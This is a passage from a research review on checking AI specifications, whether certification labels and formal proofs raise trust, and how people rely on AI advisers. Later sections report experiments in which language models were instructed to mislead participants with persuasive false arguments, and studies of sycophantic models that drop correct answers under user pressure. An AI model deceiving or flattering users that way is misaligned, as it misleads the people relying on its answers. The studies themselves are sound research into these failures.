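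The choice of examples matters. Someone who sees three good outcomes will probably approve the rule, as people did when they drew their own winning routes. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for edge cases and show them to the user. For the robo-adviser, it could search the portfolios that the rule permits and show the client the one with the highest fees. If she sees a low-risk portfolio that charges 4% a year, she can reject the rule without reading it. But the software has to be designed to compare fees. If it varied only the level of risk, she would never see this portfolio.

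Siu and colleagues also suggest letting people choose between specifications instead of approving or rejecting one. A tool could find a portfolio that one rule permits and another forbids, and ask the client whether she would accept it. Each answer eliminates the rules that conflict with it. If every question eliminated half the remaining rules, four questions would reduce 16 candidates to one. The client doesn't have to reason about every case at once, but this method can't find the right rule if it isn't among the 16.

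*ConformalNL2LTL* translates commands to robots into LTL, prompts the user for help with some parts when needed, and uses conformal prediction to guarantee that a chosen share of translations will be correct. But people often disagree about what a request like "keep my money safe" means, and the guarantee can fail if a new user interprets an ambiguous command differently from the person who supplied the calibration examples.

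Engineers can also test a specification by deliberately breaking the program. If the verifier still accepts it, the specification may have a gap. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of code, and it rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification. For the three functions they tried, it needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. A customer who would never understand the original specification could see from this result that something was wrong with it.

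The best measured gains so far come from automatic tests like those of Agarwal and colleagues, which run a specification on known cases. These tests caught the faults that GPT-5.3-Codex missed when it judged its own work. The measured evidence for helping people is much weaker. Hurley and colleagues found a small and uncertain difference, but their participants had to find their own examples, so the result doesn't settle whether examples chosen by software would help.

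Some systems build a controller directly from a person's command, so she never has to check a separate program against the formula. But sometimes no controller can do what she asked. Suppose a client tells her robo-adviser never to sell shares at a loss, always to keep £10,000 in cash, and to avoid tobacco companies. If she withdraws cash during a crash, the adviser may have to break one of the first two rules. If the adviser reported only that her instructions were impossible, she would not know which to change. *STLSat* (2026) gives a method for finding a smallest set of conflicting STL requirements. Here it would pick out the first two rules but not the tobacco rule, and the client could then decide whether to sell at a loss or let her cash fall below £10,000.

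## Whether people trust a system more when told it is proven or certified

Few clients will study a robo-adviser's specification, even with a tool that shows them what the specification permits. Most will see only a claim that the system has been verified, or a certifier's logo. Researchers have tested whether such cues affect trust by giving people different descriptions of the same system.

### The robo-adviser experiment

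Tausch and colleagues recruited 520 people in Germany in the winter of 2024–25. Each participant imagined inheriting €100,000 and asking an online bank to help invest it. One group got the bank's AI adviser, FinBot, with no information about quality checks. A second group read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot. A third read that a formal proof guaranteed FinBot's "correct functioning", and the fourth got a certified human adviser.

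Everyone answered the adviser's questions about their finances and saw the same portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. They then decided how much of the €100,000 to hand over and rated the adviser.

| | No assurance | Certified | Formally verified | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Dependability (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
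| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Trust did not differ significantly among the three AI advisers, and it was lowest for the one with a proof. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true effect of the proof between a fall of 0.34 points and a rise of 0.10. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that this description of a proof does not raise trust by much.

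The result for investment is much less clear. Two statistical tests showed no significant difference between the AI advisers (p = 0.54 and p = 0.42), although the median of €65,000 seems to suggest that verification is "decisive for investment behavior", the possibility raised in the paper's title. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge the test results but still call the gap in the descriptive figures "quite obvious".

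The median is unreliable here because people favour round numbers. Suppose 66 of 129 people invest €50,000 or less and the other 63 invest €65,000 or more. The median is €50,000, but if two people moved from €50,000 to €65,000, it would rise to €65,000. Average investment differs by only about €4,300 between the unassured and verified advisers, with a rough 95% interval from −€3,000 to €12,000. A proof might make people invest a good deal more or slightly less, and the experiment was too small to tell.

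The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better, and they agreed more strongly with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". Tausch and colleagues welcome this as a clearer mental model, but they measured only how well people thought they understood FinBot. The description of the proof gave people some idea of what to expect from FinBot, but did not explain how it chooses funds. Clients who wrongly feel they understand their adviser may ask fewer questions.

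### One report of a gain or loss

At the end of the experiment, half the participants learned that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They had also read that market conditions were partly responsible. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, so the average person in the first group trusted the adviser more than about nine in ten people in the second group did.

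Some change in trust after a gain or loss would be reasonable. Suppose a good adviser earns 4% a year on average and a mediocre one 3%, and luck gives five-year averages a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. A client who thinks her adviser is equally likely to be good or mediocre should raise the probability that he is good from 50% to 58% if his five-year average is a 10% gain, and lower it to 42% if it is a 3% loss. On these assumptions a single result is weak evidence, yet it affected trust far more than the proof did.

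Tausch and colleagues also expected a loss to damage trust most in the verified adviser, since people who had read about a proof might feel let down. They found no clear sign of this. If anything, the human adviser, whom people trusted most at the start, may have lost the most trust.

### What the experiment leaves open

Everyone in the experiment received €3.07 whatever they decided, so nobody could gain or lose money. Jacovi and colleagues would say that there was little trust to measure. Tausch and colleagues admit the problem but point out that imaginary gains and losses changed people's ratings, so the scenario did engage them. This is a good reply for the ratings but less convincing for the investments, because people risked none of their own money when they entrusted an imaginary inheritance to an imaginary adviser. Tausch and colleagues plan a further study with financial incentives.

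The explanation of the proof was also brief. The introductory text said that a computer had checked FinBot's results and that FinBot would reliably deliver what it was supposed to. It did not say which behaviour had been proved, though a mock web page gave more information. A reader who has never heard of formal verification may find it hard to tell such a text from advertising.

The warnings attached to the certificate and the proof could also explain the result. Participants may have gained confidence from the claim and then lost it when they read the warning. Researchers could test this by adding a group that sees only the claim. But a responsible firm would include the warning, so the combination Tausch and colleagues tested is the one that matters in practice.

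Similarly, *In seal we trust?*, an earlier experiment by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), found that trust seals generally had no effect on people's trust in AI systems. Participants most wanted verification, although they understood seals for it the least. Surveys of which seals people want may therefore overestimate how much those seals will change their trust. Wanting verification can still be reasonable. A patient, for example, can sensibly want an expert to check her scan without knowing how to interpret the expert's report.

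### Experiments in which labels raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) found that a certification label raised people's reported trust in AI. The study surveyed 302 people, representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about a certification label and rated the same systems again, imagining that the systems had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

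*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with separate groups. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to interview. Some saw a label for "trustworthy AI" and others saw none. In one of these experiments, with 128 participants, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale. In the other, with 232 participants, a simple label raised it by 2.06 points, and a fuller label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63.

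The third experiment used the fuller label with 846 people chosen to represent the British population, and the effect was only about 0.8 points. This experiment deserves the most weight because the first two recruited participants through social media and direct messages. The label's effect was about the same for high-stakes and low-stakes systems, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

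The next table converts these results to a common scale, where 100 is the distance from the lowest possible rating to the highest. The figures from de Almeida and colleagues measure trust in competence.

| Experiment | Who gave the ratings being compared | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tausch and colleagues, proof | Separate groups | −3.0 |
| Tausch and colleagues, certificate | Separate groups | −2.5 |
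| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | The same people, before and after | +9.1 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | The same people, before and after | +6.6 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | Separate groups | +15.8 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second experiment, fuller label | Separate groups | +43.8 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | Separate groups | +13.2 |

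Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict. A rise of 9 points would be 0.36 on the trust scale that Tausch and colleagues used, well above the largest increase from a proof that is consistent with their data, 0.10.

### Why the results differ

Participants who rate a system, read about a label and rate it again can easily guess what the researchers are looking for. Scharowski and colleagues had no group that rated the system twice without a label, so they can't tell how much of the rise came from the label rather than from being asked twice. These problems can't fully explain the rise, since de Almeida and colleagues found a larger effect with separate groups.

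The wording of the labels probably matters more. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI. They then answered questions about whether it was competent and cared about their well-being. Anyone who believed the text had largely been told the answer. Tausch and colleagues used labels with narrower, qualified claims. De Almeida and colleagues also didn't check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

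The two experiments also gave participants different amounts of information besides the label. MyJob participants read only a short description of the system, so the label was one of the few things they knew about it. FinBot participants had been introduced to the bank, answered the adviser's questions and looked at a portfolio. Those who thought the portfolio risky trusted the adviser less (a correlation of −0.48). People who see a seal on a real product also see everything else on the screen, so the FinBot experiment is the more realistic of the two in this respect.

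Tausch and colleagues mention another explanation, from research on websites: a seal helps only when trust is below some threshold, because above it people already trust the system enough. The smaller gain for low-stakes systems in the Swiss survey fits this idea. But trust in FinBot without assurance was near the middle of the scale, about where trust in the Swiss high-stakes systems began, and assurance didn't raise it. The threshold would have to be lower for robo-advisers than for medical diagnosis, and there seems to be no independent reason to think it is.

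### What people read into a label

The Swiss survey used an existing label for digital services, with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. "Reliability" here includes things like keeping the service running. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed that the label had no figure for accuracy. One wanted to know whether an AI system was right 99% of the time or only 80%. Some worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust".

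The survey suggests they had reason to worry. People's trust in AI for uses such as medical diagnosis rose after they read about a label that doesn't measure how often a diagnosis is right. A patient who sees the label has a reason to trust the system with her data, but she may also trust it with her diagnosis, which the label doesn't cover. Only 55% of participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns, though 71% said it would make them more likely to accept an AI system's decision.

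Some of the criteria's names were also unclear to interviewees. Eleven of the 12 correctly guessed what "security" covered, but only two did so for "fair user interaction".

### Who issues the label

Interviewees told Scharowski and colleagues that the issuer should have no financial ties to the firms it assesses, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation. This agrees with the one positive result in the 2024 study of seals, where trust in the AI system rose if people trusted the institution behind the seal.

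That result has two possible explanations. People may transfer their trust from a respected institution to the system it approves, which is how a certificate should work. Or some people may be more trusting than others, of both institutions and AI systems. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show randomly chosen groups the same seal under different issuers' names.

A certificate from a well-known organization does not always make people trust a system more. Tausch and colleagues chose TÜV partly because most Germans know it, but its certificate had no measurable effect on trust in FinBot. The certificate came with a warning, so people may have trusted TÜV completely and still concluded that it had not checked what they cared about.

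### Graded labels and missing labels

With a pass-or-fail seal, people can't tell whether a product without one failed the test or was never tested. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tried a graded label that looks like a traffic light. Green meant that a product met criteria for trustworthy AI to a high degree, and red meant to a low degree. She showed 100 people 16 imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some without a label and some with an advertising slogan.

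People trusted a product more, and were more willing to use it, when it had a higher grade. The slogans made no difference to trust. People who said they knew more about AI trusted green products more, and red ones less, than others did. Everyone saw all three colours, so they may have paid more attention to the grades than a shopper would.

Products without a label got about the same trust as those with a yellow light. If labels are voluntary, firms whose products would get a red light have an incentive to leave the label off, because buyers would trust those products as if they had a yellow light. Regulators could prevent this by making the label compulsory.

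De Almeida and colleagues found that a missing label can also lower trust in a product. Participants who had rated a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 3.92 out of 7 for competence, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no label on either system. The researchers had told everyone that the unlabelled system had no certificate, while Pfeuffer left its absence unexplained. Shoppers are usually in the position of Pfeuffer's participants, because firms rarely tell them when a product has no certificate.

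In the earlier example of 80 sound and 20 faulty robo-advisers, a seal raises the chance that an adviser is sound from 80% to 93%. If every firm has to apply, a missing seal lowers that chance to 22%, because only 4 of the 18 advisers that fail are sound. A client should then react far more strongly to a missing seal than to a seal. The participants reacted more strongly to the label, gaining about 0.8 points of trust from it and losing about 0.3 from its absence. But they had no reason to think that every firm had applied, so their milder reaction to the missing label may have been sensible.

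### Guarantees that vary in strength

A system can be labelled "formally verified" whether the proof covers a demanding rule or a trivial one. Privacy is a close parallel, because firms can also give mathematical guarantees of different strengths about what their data reveals.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated imaginary products with labels for low, intermediate or high levels of data security and privacy. People trusted products more when the label showed a higher level. They also trusted products more when the label used text instead of a traffic light, even though both kinds showed the same levels. So their trust depended partly on the label's design, which doesn't affect how well a product protects data.

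Those labels gave a grade without a mathematical guarantee behind it. Differential privacy provides such a guarantee by adding random noise, so that the result reveals little about any one person. In the version where each person's answer is scrambled before it leaves her phone, the guarantee is

*Pr(report | true answer) ≤ e^ε × Pr(report | any other answer)*

The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy. Suppose an app asks whether a user has ever defaulted on a loan, then scrambles the answer only as much as *ε* requires.

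| *ε* | Chance that the app reports "yes" if she has | Chance that it reports "yes" if she has not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

A firm can truthfully advertise all three versions as differentially private. At 0.1, the report reveals almost nothing about her, while at 5 it reveals nearly as much as the truth would. A user can't tell from the method's name which version she is getting, but she can judge the protection from the percentages without understanding the proof.

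This also suggests a better experiment on proofs. Researchers could tell one group that no cautious client will ever have more than 40% of her money in risky assets, and give another group the same guarantee with a limit of 95%. Both statements could be proved, but the second offers hardly any protection. If both groups trusted the adviser equally, they would be responding to the word "proved" and not to what the proof covers. Tausch and colleagues gave everyone in their verified group the same guarantee, so their results can't show whether people would notice the difference.

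### Whether the trust was warranted

Whether a seal produces warranted trust depends on the certifier as well as the user. Let *p* and *q* again be the chances that a sound and a faulty system get the seal, and let *L* be the amount by which the seal raises trust. The average difference in trust between sound and faulty systems is then

*(p − q) × L*

If a certifier passes 95% of sound systems and 30% of faulty ones, and its seal raises trust by 9.1 points, as in the Swiss survey, people would trust sound systems an average of 5.9 points more than faulty ones. If it passes every system, the difference is zero, however much the seal raises trust. A sound verifier passes no system that breaks the rule it checks (*q* = 0), but in the robo-adviser experiment the rise in trust (*L*) was also about zero, so clients trusted systems that passed about as much as those that didn't.

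The experiments on labels measured only *L*. Pfeuffer assigned grades to imaginary products at random, and Scharowski and de Almeida and their colleagues described systems that nobody used. None varied the real quality of a system, so none could show that people's trust was warranted. The robo-adviser experiment didn't vary quality either, because its report of gains and losses changed the adviser's results but not the adviser.

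*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It simulated a market for AI products, varied how many of the products were bad and how much information buyers received, and compared buyers' choices with those of an ideally rational person. This comparison can show whether people respond to a disclosure as much as they should.

Wischnewski and three colleagues went further and had people use an AI system, in a paper listed in RC Trust's *Portrait of Magdalena Wischnewski*. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary that shares the paper's title, 644 people used the system to identify bacterial infestations, and the study accounted for its reliability. A certificate raised people's trust before they used the system and made them less vigilant, but both effects diminished once they had used it.

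If that holds more widely, a certificate affects trust most before people have used the system themselves. This is fairly harmless when mistakes are minor and obvious, because users soon learn how reliable the system is. But a robo-adviser's client may wait years for useful evidence, and the certificate may make her less watchful in the meantime.

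## Whether people rely more on systems that are more reliable

Early research seemed to disagree about whether people learn from experience how reliable a system is. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people trust an algorithm too little after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people trust algorithms too much. Both can be true if people start with high trust and lose it when they see mistakes. But people need to know the right answer to see a mistake, and they often ask for advice because they don't know it.

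### Learning from right and wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with language models as advisers. Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got only about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the adviser "may not always be correct".

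In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched answers made a mistake. The table shows how many people the adviser persuaded on this question. "Feedback" means that participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser right on all of the first four | Right on half | Right on none |
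|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (sure) | Yes | 67% | no group | 21% |
| 3 (sure) | No | 38% | no group | 48% |

People relied far more on the adviser with the better record when they had feedback, but the record made no detectable difference without it. In the third experiment, more people relied on the always-wrong adviser than on the always-right one, though chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.35). By a rough calculation, the true effect of a perfect record on reliance was between a fall of 30 percentage points and a rise of 10. The two advisers' reliability differed by 100 points, so even a 10-point rise would mean that reliance hardly followed reliability. By the causal test, most of the trust in the group without feedback was unwarranted.

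The 61% in the first experiment is less alarming than it looks, because these people had little confidence in their own answers. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability *(1 − c)/2*, which averaged 40% in this experiment. In the third experiment, average confidence was 95%, so the chance rate was about 3%, and the 21% who followed the always-wrong adviser were not clearly above it (p = 0.07). Even so, an ideal user would have done the opposite of whatever this adviser recommended, because on a two-choice question an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right.

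Judging by the two records, the 67% who gave up a correct answer to follow a previously reliable adviser chose sensibly, even though this counts as overreliance. The researchers had chosen questions so that each participant's initial answers, though confident, were wrong on two of the first four, while the adviser was right on all four. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating from a short record, puts the adviser's chance of being right again at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, and the participant's at (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50%. Following the adviser led to a wrong answer only because the researchers had arranged for it to be wrong. Users of any good system face the same problem, since a better record makes them more likely to accept its rare mistakes.

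### Doubting an answer without doubting its source

People without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. In the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet those who had resisted several false answers were just as likely as the others to accept the adviser's answer on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

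People's ratings also reflected differences between advisers that their behaviour didn't. In the second experiment, people without feedback rated how often their adviser had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, but followed both about 90% of the time. With feedback, people rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. A firm that surveyed them would have concluded that they were suitably sceptical, but 61% of them still followed the adviser.

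In all four experiments, how well people resisted false answers depended on how confident they were in their first answer. When people were 50% confident, a language model was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. When they were 90% confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

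Even with feedback, people couldn't tell why an adviser was wrong. Someone had instructed the always-wrong adviser to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors. The cause matters because a client who thinks her robo-adviser makes honest errors might expect them to go in all directions, while a robo-adviser built to favour the firm's own funds would err towards those funds every time.

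These experiments were short, with only five conversations between each participant and the adviser. Most participants were students, and nobody earned extra money for right answers. The models were also told to persuade and allowed to lie, and an ordinary chatbot's honest mistakes may be more or less convincing. In ordinary life, people also get hints about reliability that fall between a full answer key and nothing, such as a friend's disagreement. Still, the advisers differed as much as two advisers can, and the third experiment assigned feedback at random, so this is strong evidence that people need some outside check on the answers.

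### Human advisers and bare hints

In the fourth experiment, 263 people took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers didn't say which, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 correctly judged it to be an AI. Everyone got feedback, and the adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions. The table again shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

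| Adviser | Right on all of the first four | Right on half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

Over all five questions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. A flawed record lowered agreement with GPT-5 by 35 points and with human advisers by only 6. People therefore held mistakes against GPT-5 more than against a person, as algorithm aversion would predict. But they followed an error-prone GPT-5 at least as often as a person who had made no mistakes.

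This doesn't mean that people would choose an AI over an expert, because the human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when defending a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. When Tausch and colleagues compared a professional human adviser with a robo-adviser, people trusted the human at least as much.

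A good record probably earns a language model some trust, although Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". When GPT-5 disagreed with people on the first question, before it had any record, 83% of them gave in. After it had given four right answers, 90% did, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-5 was usually right when it disagreed with people on the first question and right only half the time on the last, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. When the researchers corrected for this, the rise was from 74% to 90%.

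*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) also found that people gave an AI little credit for being right. In its simulation, 157 people planned a semester's courses with a human adviser, who sometimes missed an invalid course. In some groups, an AI assistant caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable, but people still trusted the adviser less after a mistake, and they didn't trust the AI more for catching it. One catch is only slight evidence that an AI is reliable, and people who already expected an AI to be good at checking timetables had little to learn from it.

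Other groups in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues received only a hint, a single message stating which answer was correct. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversations produced a similar pattern, which suggests that people were learning whether the source's answers tended to be right rather than building a relationship with it.

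Conversation separately made people more likely to follow advice. On the fifth question, where the advice was always wrong, 42% of people gave up a correct answer to follow advice that came with arguments, compared with 17% who did so for a bare hint.

### Which uses give people feedback

In these experiments, feedback arrived within seconds and was always correct. Few uses of AI provide feedback nearly as fast and reliable. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on financial, dietary and career advice comes late, that the result of a job application or a business decision depends on many things besides the advice, and that some historical, political and personal questions never get a settled answer. The table adds three uses where feedback is quicker.

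| Use | When the user learns whether the AI was right | Why she may learn the wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code that has good tests | Within minutes | Tests miss rare faults |
| Driving directions | On arrival | She never sees how long the other route would have taken |
| Diagnosing a skin lesion | After a biopsy | Doctors may not take a biopsy if the program calls a lesion harmless |
| Applying for a job | After weeks or months | The employer had other reasons |
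| Investing or choosing a career | After years | Luck affects the result |
| Handling a quarrel with a friend | Perhaps never | There may be no right answer |

In the skin lesion case, the clinic gets good feedback about only one kind of error. If the program wrongly classifies a mole as cancerous, the biopsy reveals the mistake. If it wrongly classifies a cancer as harmless and the doctor agrees, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient returns with symptoms. The doctor could come to think the program is too cautious when it is actually missing cancers.

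Users also need more feedback to notice a small change than a large one. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, and its user concludes that it has got worse if she finds at least three mistakes in ten checked answers. She will notice the fall 83% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 7% of the time if nothing had changed. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, even 100 checked answers are less informative than those ten. A user who treats eight or more mistakes as a warning would notice the fall 79% of the time and raise a false alarm 13% of the time. The experiments by Jones and colleagues therefore show that people can learn from feedback when the difference is very large. Holland and colleagues' participants, whose aid's reliability changed by only 10 points at each step, adjusted their reliance much less.

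It is even harder for a robo-adviser's client to judge its reliability from results. If luck gives each year's return a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, she would need about 400 years of returns before a one-point difference between a good adviser and a mediocre one was twice its standard error. Her bank can't avoid this problem by pooling its clients' results, because the same market affects all of them. People still react strongly to such evidence. Tausch and colleagues found that a single report of gains or losses changed trust far more than a proof did.

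### A formal model and a random number

Some systems give users predictions that the users can compare with events as they happen. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, tested whether such predictions have to be accurate to be useful. They asked 180 people to run a simulated fleet of drones and deliver 40 parcels within six minutes and a budget of £2,000. Operators could use between three and ten drones, and add or remove them at any time. Running *n* drones cost *0.1n² + 1.3* pounds a second, so going from six drones to seven raised the cost from £4.90 to £6.20 a second.

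Some operators saw a predicted finishing time from a formal model. The model divides the area into regions and each battery's charge into five levels, and specifies how quickly drones move between regions and lose or regain charge. A program called PRISM, which checks properties of such models, simulates the rest of the mission many times and estimates

*P(all parcels delivered by time T)*

The screen showed when this probability would reach 99% and how adding or removing a drone would change that time. Other operators saw a fake prediction, the current time plus a random delay of 200 to 400 seconds. A third version of the screen had no prediction.

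There were three comparisons, each with 60 people who flew one mission with each of two screens.

| Comparison | Finished within six minutes | Average cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction / formal model | 48.3% / 76.7% | £52.85 / £52.83 |
| No prediction / random | 41.7% / 76.7% | £51.46 / £54.40 |
| Formal model / random | 76.7% / 81.7% | £53.51 / £55.47 |

The random prediction seems to have helped people finish on time just as much as the real one did. But Abioye and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first two comparisons. The screens with a prediction also showed how much each extra drone would cost, and the screen without one didn't, so some of the improvement may have come from showing the prices.

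The comparison between the two predictions doesn't have this problem. Finishing times and the number of parcels delivered did not differ significantly. With the formal model, operators used fewer drones, which saved £1.96 per delivery, or about £78 over 40 deliveries. This result is uncertain because the researchers tested four outcomes. A standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and the saving had a p-value of 0.034. The budget was also nearly impossible to meet, and only seven of the 120 missions in this comparison finished within both limits.

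The random prediction probably worked because it was too pessimistic. It never showed a finishing time less than 200 seconds away. At the start of the mission, 20% of its predictions fell after the six-minute target. After one minute half of them did, and after 160 seconds all of them did, even if only one parcel remained. These warnings gave operators a reason to add drones, which got the parcels delivered faster but cost more. A random prediction that was too optimistic might well have made people finish late. The experiment therefore shows that a better result is weak evidence that people were relying on good information, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant.

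It is unknown whether operators trusted the accurate prediction more. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) wrote in their first report on the project, *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, that they had not examined how accuracy affects trust, and proposed collecting data on it. The full study included a 12-item trust questionnaire, but the researchers left it out of their analysis because people's answers to its items were too inconsistent with one another. The remaining evidence comes from comments by people who compared a prediction with no prediction. Five of the 20 who commented on the random prediction complained about its accuracy, compared with one of the 20 who commented on the formal model's. Some operators evidently noticed that the random number was meaningless, but the comments were voluntary, so we can't tell from them how many did.

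### What raises trust without raising reliability

People who can't judge whether an answer is right can still judge how well it is expressed and how it makes them feel. The difference between bare hints and conversations suggests that fluent arguments make people rely on wrong answers. Length may contribute, since GPT-5's messages were much longer than people's, but none of these experiments varied length alone. Within the conversations, exchanging more messages did not make people more likely to agree.

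Agreement is another such property. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with its users and flatter them, even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy above agreement, one got no special instructions, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, and one was told to be strongly sycophantic. All four got 53% to 54% of answers right on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right on 82% of the questions, the default version on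 60%, the mildly sycophantic one on 45% and the strongly sycophantic one on 9%.

Two hundred people then each discussed three political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated their trust in the accurate version at 3.73 out of 5 and in the default version at 4.26. Ratings for the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those for the default. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. But there was no sign that people trusted the strongly sycophantic version much less than the default, even though it gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

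The topics had no right answers, so these people weren't ignoring visible mistakes. Naveed and Fain also can't separate the effect of agreement on trust from the effect of manner. They told the accurate version to be respectful, but people rated it as less respectful than the others and may have trusted it less for that reason. If so, a developer might be able to make it more likeable without making it less accurate, though the experiment did not test this.

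Blatant flattery is less effective. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that separately varied whether a model agreed with them and whether it complimented them. Agreement raised trust when the model's tone was neutral, but lowered it when the model also complimented them, because people then found the agreement less authentic. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared answers that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. People noticed the flattery, and in most cases they found mildly supportive answers warmer than extremely flattering ones.

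Jones and colleagues' results fit less neatly. An adviser that began a conversation with flattery had about 2.5 times the odds of winning the argument. But the flattery wasn't assigned at random, so it may have gone to people who were easier to persuade anyway. GPT-5 also won most of its arguments, though it flattered people much less often than GPT-4.5 did.

Some users do trust a model less when it flatters them. In the online discussions about ChatGPT that *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) covers, about 1.3% reported that sycophancy had damaged their trust. One user wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation". The figure doesn't measure how common this reaction is, because people who don't notice the flattery have no reason to write about it. Sycophancy is even harder to notice when the model agrees in a neutral tone.

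Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the models' replies in about 3,700 pairs of messages from real conversations, making the tone warmer but keeping the content the same. They trained five models on these replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12 when the user sounded sad.

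The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably have missed the problem. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, blunt style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warm models' extra errors came from warmth rather than retraining. A later journal version has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

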